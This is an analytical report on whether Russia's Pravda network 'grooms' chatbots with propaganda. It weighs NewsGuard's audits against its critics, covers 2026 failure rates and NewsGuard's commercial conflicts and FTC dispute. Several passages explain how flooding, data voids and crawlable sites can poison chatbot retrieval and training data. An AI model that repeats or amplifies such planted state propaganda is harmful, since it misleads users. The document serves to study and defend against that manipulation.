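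Alyukov and colleagues overstated this charge in their journal article. They wrote that NewsGuard had conflated repeated claims with claims that chatbots "flagged as disinformation", but NewsGuard's rules count an answer as a debunk if it classifies the claim as misinformation. Answers with caveats probably don't explain much of the gap between the two studies either. They made up 29 of the 181 failures in the June 2024 audit. If their share was the same in March 2025, removing them would lower the failure rate from 33.55% to about 28%, still far above 5%.

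The rest of the gap probably comes from the choice of claims, the malign prompts and the seven weeks between the publication of the Pravda audit and the second test. Some companies may have reacted to the publicity during those weeks. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda directly in March 2025 and instead quoted the network's posts on the Russian social network VK. But Copilot was the chatbot that Alyukov and colleagues found linking to Pravda in late April, so the change must have come later or been less complete than The Decoder reports.

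### How flooding and data voids work together

Sadeghi also sees data voids as part of the problem. Her Lawfare op-ed is largely about them, and she uses the invented pilot Jepp Hansen as a "textbook example" of propagandists exploiting one. *Talking points*, an investigation for ISD (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), likewise describes grooming as an attempt to target data voids. The disagreement is over whether it matters how much propagandists publish and what they intend, or whether chatbots would pick up poor sources on these topics anyway.

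Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda is targeting voids, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. They argue that it would concentrate on obscure topics if it were targeting voids. But it may not need to, because automated copying costs very little and a network that republishes everything will fill many obscure gaps without anyone choosing them. If flooding worked only where it had no competition, we would expect links to appear only on obscure topics.

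Results in other languages suggest that both explanations are partly right. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, found fail rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese. Plenty is written in both languages, but much of the news comes from state-controlled outlets. Gaelic has little news of any kind, so a few translated Pravda articles could make up much of what a search finds.

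Volume can also affect a model through its training data. *State media control influences large language models* found that models were more favourable to governments when users wrote in the languages of countries with less media freedom. It also found material scripted or curated by the Chinese state in training datasets. This supports the idea that governments can influence chatbots by publishing a lot, but these are national media systems with large audiences. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, attributes chatbots' frequent citation of state-aligned media to its volume, global reach and accessibility, whereas Pravda publishes a lot but has hardly any readers.

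Crawlers can miss the articles on a site that publishes a lot if they can't read its pages. DFRLab found that many sites in Glassbridge, a pro-China network, use JavaScript to load their articles. Common Crawl's software does not run JavaScript, so the archived pages DFRLab checked contained no article text. By contrast, Pravda's English site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes them easy to collect.

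The best evidence that reliable reporting helps comes from *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, a working paper by Morgan Wack and other researchers. They collected 2,268 answers from four leading models about 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. The models rejected 93% of the fabrications that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, compared with 76% of the rest.

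The fact-checks may not account for all of that difference. Fact-checkers tend to choose claims that have already attracted attention, and ordinary news coverage of those claims could also help a model reject them. But the models echoed the specific vocabulary of corrections available when they were trained, which suggests that they learned from the fact-checks themselves.

Even so, filling a void does not always correct a chatbot's answers. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several chatbots gave misinformation about false claims both before and after the charity had written about them. In July 2025, NewsGuard found that some chatbots gave hoax sites the same weight as authoritative fact-checks. It thought they were treating repetition as a sign of consensus. If so, flooding could work even without a void. A source filter would help in these cases, because a good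 source exists and the chatbot only has to use it over the others.

Alyukov and colleagues instead want search engines to put warnings on data-void queries and pass those warnings to chatbots. They also want search engines to work with news organisations to fill voids in advance, and they call for more support for quality journalism. These measures would help with false claims that no one has catalogued, but only if someone anticipated the topic or detected the void quickly. They would do little about malign prompts, since a user who wants propaganda will ignore a warning.

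The researchers also worry that exaggerating Russia's success could itself do harm. They note that Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state broadcaster RT, cites Western research to promote its supposed influence. Sadeghi and Blachez are open to this criticism, because they wrote that their 33% result validated Dougan's promise of a powerful new channel for Kremlin disinformation.

### Failure rates in 2026

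NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten claims in January 2026 and found that they repeated false claims more than 28% of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026*, 2026). The rate had fallen from 35% in August 2025, although NewsGuard puts the Pravda network's output at 6.3 million articles in 2025, up from an estimated 3.6 million in 2024. If volume were the main cause of false answers, we might expect the rate to have risen, but the claims and the models had changed too, so the fall is only weak evidence against flooding as the main cause.

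Claude did best in all seven audits NewsGuard published between March 2025 and February 2026. But Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) reported in *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* that it had become more vulnerable. They tested the free version in late April 2026 on ten Russian and ten Iranian claims.

| Claims | Neutral and leading prompts | Malign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 3 of 20 false | 2 of 10 false |
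| Iranian | 4 of 20 false | 0 of 10 false |

In one case, Claude confirmed a claim that 450 Ukrainians a month were dying trying to cross the Tisza river into Hungary to avoid the draft. It cited a Pravda site and an RT article, but the RT article gave a total of 45 deaths. Claude cited Russian state-affiliated media in all three false answers to neutral and leading prompts about Russian claims. In the seven earlier audits, it had cited such media in 4% of answers to similar prompts.

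Three answers out of 20 are not much evidence of a trend. If Claude's rate had stayed at 4%, chance would produce three or more such answers about one time in 23. Claude gave false answers to two of the 20 malign prompts and seven of the 40 neutral and leading ones, so the charge that provocative prompts raise the failure rate does not hold here.

Marc Faddoul, director of the Paris-based nonprofit AI Forensics, suggested to NewsGuard that coverage of Pravda might be part of the problem. Articles exposing the network often mention its sites, and search engines that treat links as a sign of importance could rank those sites higher. If so, journalists and researchers could limit this effect by not linking to them.

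The NPR test in August 2026 had more favourable results. Two NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods, and NPR put them to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot rejected the premise. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three quarters of the time and failed to challenge them in 12 of 180 answers. In 18 of 120 searches, the relevant links on the first page offered only false information, which NPR counted as a failure.

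The failure rate in these results could be put at 7% or about 25%, depending on whether answers that neither debunked a claim nor left it unchallenged count as failures. Wack's working paper found a similar middle group. The models repeated disinformation in only 3% of cases, but another 16% of answers would have left users unable to tell whether the claim was true. NewsGuard's strict scoring system counts many such answers as failures, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim.

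Google objected that NPR's queries were "rare" and that many of the answers NPR had classed as failures still offered useful context and links. The first objection is fair if the results are treated as an error rate for everyday searches, since NPR chose questions about known falsehoods. But people who hear a false story may well search for its details, and a data void matters most in those searches. The companies could report how often people do this, and Alyukov and colleagues have asked them to publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots.

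## The objection that NewsGuard sells the remedy it recommends

NewsGuard chooses which false claims to test, writes the questions, grades the answers and publishes the failure rate. It then sells AI companies the source ratings, list of false claims and further testing that it recommends as the remedy. A higher failure rate strengthens its sales pitch, and outsiders can't fully check the rate because NewsGuard has not released all its prompts. Sadeghi worked on both the testing and the products. She ran audits, recommended NewsGuard's FAILSafe by name in Lawfare, and at one point held the title of director of intelligence products.

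The case that NewsGuard has a conflict of interest is mostly an inference from its own announcements, because its best-known critics have not made quite this argument. Alyukov and colleagues criticise its methods but don't discuss what it sells. heise online's *Poisoning training data*, a German news report on the Pravda audit, mentions only that NewsGuard is a private company that has faced criticism. Mike Benz, a former State Department official who campaigns against online censorship, comes closer in the Washington Free Beacon's *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models*. He fears that a "highly biased private firm could influence or effectively control the sources" behind AI answers, but his complaint is about bias and power, not about a tester who profits from bad results.

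### How the audits help to sell the products

Axios reported the Pravda audit on 6 March 2025. Four days later NewsGuard launched FAILSafe, short for Foreign Adversary Infection of LLMs Safety Service. In the announcement, NewsGuard (2025) cited the audit's 33% result as evidence of "an urgent problem for AI companies". The service has four parts:

- a feed of false claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian influence operations, with the wording of each claim and where it has appeared
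- a database of the websites and social media accounts that spread the claims, so that chatbots can avoid them during retrieval
- periodic tests of a company's AI products by NewsGuard's analysts
- briefings and alerts about new campaigns.

At the time, NewsGuard's database held over 500 state-sponsored claims, and analysts were adding about three a week. A service like this takes more than four days to build, so NewsGuard was presumably preparing it while its analysts were working on the audit. The company would have known that a high failure rate would help the launch, though that doesn't mean anyone adjusted the results.

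An earlier product is clearer evidence of the conflict. In July 2023, four days after seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, NewsGuard (2023) offered to test AI models in a "Misinformation Risk Audit". Developers would pay a nominal fee and get the results in confidence. NewsGuard would deduct the fee from the price if the developer later licensed its data, so the test was openly a first step towards a sale.

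| Date | Product | Warning or finding in the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | NewsGuard for AI, which licenses ratings and false-claim data | AI could become the "next great misinformation superspreader" |
| July 2023 | Misinformation Risk Audit | ChatGPT-4 spread 100 out of 100 false claims on request |
| March 2025 | FAILSafe | Ten chatbots repeated Pravda's claims 33% of the time |
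| May 2026 | Browser extension for ChatGPT and Gemini | Leading chatbots repeat false claims 28.79% of the time |
| June 2026 | NewsGuard AI, a chatbot | Leading chatbots spread false claims 35% of the time |

NewsGuard's marketing seems to favour high numbers. In May 2026 NewsGuard reported a false-claim rate of 28.79%. Six weeks later it went back to 35%, the rate from August 2025, and presented it as the finding of all its audits since 2023. *Detox Your AI*, its sales page for AI companies, gives the rate as "up to 40+%", though this also covers "inaccurate information".

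It is unclear how much AI companies buy from NewsGuard. When FAILSafe launched, Eric Martin, NewsGuard's head of AI partnerships, spoke of "conversations with our AI clients". Matt Skibinski, its chief operating officer, later told the Washington Free Beacon that the AI industry had used NewsGuard's data only through FAILSafe. If so, either Martin's clients had been buying something else before the launch, such as testing, or he was using the word "clients" loosely.

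NewsGuard doesn't name its clients. Anthropic and Microsoft told the Free Beacon that they did not use NewsGuard's data to train their models, which leaves open whether they use it in other ways. The conservative outlet Blaze Media reports, in *NewsGuard sells 'misinformation' detection tool to Microsoft, other private firms*, that Microsoft bought the false-claim data.

### NewsGuard becomes a competitor

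On 23 June 2026 NewsGuard launched its own chatbot, NewsGuard AI, which costs $6 a month. According to NewsGuard, it answers only from 12,000 sources that the company considers reliable, about a third of those it has rated. It also checks answers against a catalogue of 64,000 instances of false claims. NewsGuard promises half the revenue to the publishers whose work the chatbot cites.

The company's co-founders linked the product directly to the audits. In *This chatbot wants to solve AI’s news problem*, Gordon Crovitz told CNN's Stelter that the leading AI models were vulnerable to foreign disinformation and that their makers had not fixed this. He said this was one reason "that we saw an opening in the market". Steven Brill promoted the product by saying that "in every respect, NewsGuard AI does the opposite" of existing chatbots.

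This makes the conflict worse. When NewsGuard only sold data to AI companies, it could point to a client's improvement as a success. Now it also gains if users leave ChatGPT or Gemini for NewsGuard AI, so an audit in which those chatbots do badly also promotes its own product. If the companies solved the problem without NewsGuard's help, they would have less reason to buy its data, and the public would have less reason to buy its chatbot.

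Sadeghi's audits predate NewsGuard AI. But by the time it launched, she had moved to Alethea, which also sells protection against disinformation campaigns, so she still had this kind of commercial interest.

### NewsGuard's replies

NewsGuard says its ratings are apolitical and points to the nine published criteria it applies to every site. This is a good answer to the suggestion that it scores websites arbitrarily, but it is less relevant to the audits, where the failure rate depends heavily on which false claims the analysts pick and how they phrase the questions.

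In the FAILSafe announcement, NewsGuard also notes that other organisations have investigated Pravda, including the European Digital Media Observatory, the think tank FDD, DFRLab, VIGINUM and a security company, Recorded Future. Their work makes it very unlikely that NewsGuard invented or greatly exaggerated the network to sell a product, but it does not confirm the 33% rate.

The third reply is that NewsGuard offers newer prompts to journalists and policymakers, who can contact Sadeghi for them. This does not necessarily contradict the complaint in Al Jazeera that NewsGuard had refused journalists, because those journalists had wanted the prompts from the Pravda audit itself. Neither side names the people involved.

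The critics' later journal article, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, supports its complaint about transparency with an article in the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung. It dates that article to 5 February 2025, a month before the Pravda audit came out, so either the date is wrong or the article was about something else. The critics were more open about their own study. They printed all 13 prompts, put their materials in a public archive and declared that they had no funding for the research and no competing interests.

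NewsGuard could reasonably worry that AI companies would tune their chatbots to any prompts it published. It also has a commercial reason to keep its audit data secret, since it draws the claims from a catalogue it sells. Publishing each audit's prompts and answers after, say, six months would largely deal with both concerns. By then many of the claims would have public fact-checks, and the data would be worth less to customers who pay for early warnings.

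### Naming the chatbots

Until September 2025, NewsGuard's monthly audits gave only combined results for the chatbots. In the FAQ, NewsGuard argued that all the chatbots shared the same flaws and that naming them would draw "undue attention to the lowest-performing model". It compared this to social media, where it thought criticism of individual companies had distracted people from design problems across the industry. It said it might name chatbots once they became "widely used consumer products".

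I would expect readers to want the names anyway, because the differences were large.

In the first monthly audit, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*, the worst chatbot repeated false claims 70% of the time and the best 6.67%. Each was given 30 prompts, so the worst gave 21 false answers and the best gave two, a gap far too wide to be due to chance. A user choosing between the two would have learned little from the average of 30%. NewsGuard had also been willing to name ChatGPT and Google's Bard when it advertised its testing service in 2023.

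The conflict of interest was harder to assess because NewsGuard published neither the scores nor its client list, so outsiders couldn't see whether clients did better than other companies. NewsGuard began naming the chatbots in September 2025, starting with the August results. It could solve the rest of the problem by stating in each audit which of the tested companies are customers.

### What follows from the conflict of interest

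A conflict of interest is a reason to want other people to repeat the tests, but not evidence that the results are false. Sadeghi may well have recommended FAILSafe because she thought it would work, and NewsGuard has published results that did not help its sales, including the fall in the false-claim rate after August 2025. AI companies have the opposite conflict when they report on their own products.

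Outside tests support the basic finding but not any single failure rate. Alyukov and colleagues found a 5% failure rate with different questions and stricter marking. ISD, which has no rating service, found Russian state-attributed sources in 12 of 60 results for Spanish and Italian and 9 of 60 for German and French. ISD counted citations rather than false answers, so its results can't confirm NewsGuard's rate, but they do provide independent evidence of the sourcing problem.

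The conflict of interest matters more for the remedy, which has had much less outside testing. The main direct evidence that NewsGuard's ratings and claim list work together is a 30-prompt test NewsGuard ran on its own system. Outsiders could repeat the test with false claims they choose themselves.

### The charge of bias against conservatives

The political objection is older and has been made more forcefully. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, Donald Trump's pick to lead the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to the big technology platforms about their work with NewsGuard, which he accused of being part of a "censorship cartel", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported. NewsGuard replied that the letter might violate the First Amendment by threatening private companies.

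Critics often cite the score of Newsmax, a conservative outlet. NewsGuard gives it 20 out of 100, less than half the 44.5 it gives China Daily, which the Chinese Communist Party runs. Skibinski told the Washington Free Beacon that NewsGuard counts a claim as false only if clear evidence contradicts it. He conceded that China's control of information could leave some of China Daily's false claims impossible to disprove. This is a weakness in the ratings, though it would help any government that suppresses evidence, whatever its politics.

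NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026) offers counterexamples. Fox News scores higher than the liberal channel MSNBC, and the conservative Washington Examiner scores higher than the liberal Daily Beast. Both sides are picking convenient pairs. The Free Beacon also cites several studies in which left-leaning outlets score higher on average, but that gap could come from biased raters or from real differences in editorial practice. The Complexity Science Hub's work suggests that editorial practice explains at least some of it.

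The Free Beacon did find what looks like a clear mistake by NewsGuard, which had accused it of falsely reporting that a voter registration group was working with Epic Systems, a medical records company. After the Free Beacon produced web pages describing the partnership, Skibinski agreed to remove the accusation without admitting an error. The Free Beacon has its own stake in the argument, because NewsGuard rates it and gives it a score of 80.

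How much the scores of American conservative outlets matter to an AI company depends largely on the product it uses. They hardly affect FAILSafe, because it covers Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations. They matter much more for NewsGuard AI and for any company that licenses the full ratings. A filter that dropped every site below 60 would exclude both Newsmax and China Daily. Which of the two scored higher would matter only in a system that gave higher-scoring sites more weight.

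### The dispute with the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, became involved because advertisers use NewsGuard's ratings to avoid placing ads on unreliable sites. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and soon to be its chairman, accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative and independent media. On 20 May 2025 the FTC demanded records from NewsGuard going back to 2018 on its ratings, methods, finances and customers.

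NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, but in January 2026 it asked the FTC to cancel the demand. It argued that the agency was punishing it for its journalism, and that its legal costs had exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation.

The FTC denied NewsGuard's petition. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson wrote that the agency was investigating whether advertisers had illegally used shared lists to coordinate boycotts. He noted that NewsGuard's was one of 17 outstanding demands, and that the company had not shown any change in what it published. The breadth of the investigation counts in the FTC's favour. But Ferguson was judging a complaint about his own motives, and had publicly accused NewsGuard before the investigation began.

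NewsGuard sued on 6 February 2026, saying in its complaint that the FTC had designed the demand "to burden and bleed" the company (NewsGuard, 2026). It also challenged a condition the FTC had placed on the merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic. The condition bars the merged company from making agreements that steer advertising according to political or ideological viewpoints. In September 2025, after Newsmax and others commented on a draft, the FTC expanded its definition of such viewpoints to include views on "the veracity of news reporting" and "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics".

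NewsGuard says this condition effectively bans Omnicom from using its ratings. Ferguson replies that the condition applies to every such rating company and that the merger would have made boycotts easier to organise.

On 15 April 2026 the FTC (2026) and a coalition of states announced action against what they called collusion between the largest advertising agencies. The resulting settlement placed similar limits on Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, except when an advertiser explicitly asks for such a policy. The next day the FTC withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's records and told the court that the settlement had resolved the matter, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. NewsGuard argued that the settlement had made things worse because the company could now lose business from three more agencies.

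The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, welcomed the withdrawal in *A First Amendment Win* but warned that the limits on the agencies remained. It also cited a similar case, in which a judge found that the FTC had demanded records from the liberal group Media Matters because it wanted to retaliate.

NewsGuard has not won such a ruling. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and its lawyer argued the case before a federal appeals court on 6 October 2026, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses To Block FTC Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges pressed him on what harm the company had suffered. The merger condition remained in dispute after the hearing, which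 is the latest reported step in the case.

### The risks of relying on one private rater

The FTC's restrictions apply to advertising agencies, not AI companies, but they show that a government can cut a rater off from its customers without banning the ratings. An AI company that needed approval for a merger might have to accept a similar condition. Carr's letter also suggested that using NewsGuard could endanger the legal protection platforms have for removing content in "good faith". If political pressure or legal costs forced NewsGuard to stop updating its data, a chatbot that depended on its list of false claims would soon miss new ones.

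An AI company that depends on one rater also spreads that rater's mistakes. A wrong entry on a NewsGuard page misleads the people who read it, but the same error in a widely used filter could affect answers to millions of users who never see the rating. The company could reduce this risk by comparing several raters, having its own staff review disagreements and giving publishers a way to appeal.

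A company that licenses NewsGuard's catalogue of false claims should also have someone else measure the results. NewsGuard draws its audit questions from the same catalogue, so the company would probably do better in the audits even if its chatbot got no better at handling other false claims. The company would also be buying its data, and perhaps getting its public score, from a firm that has been a competitor since June 2026.
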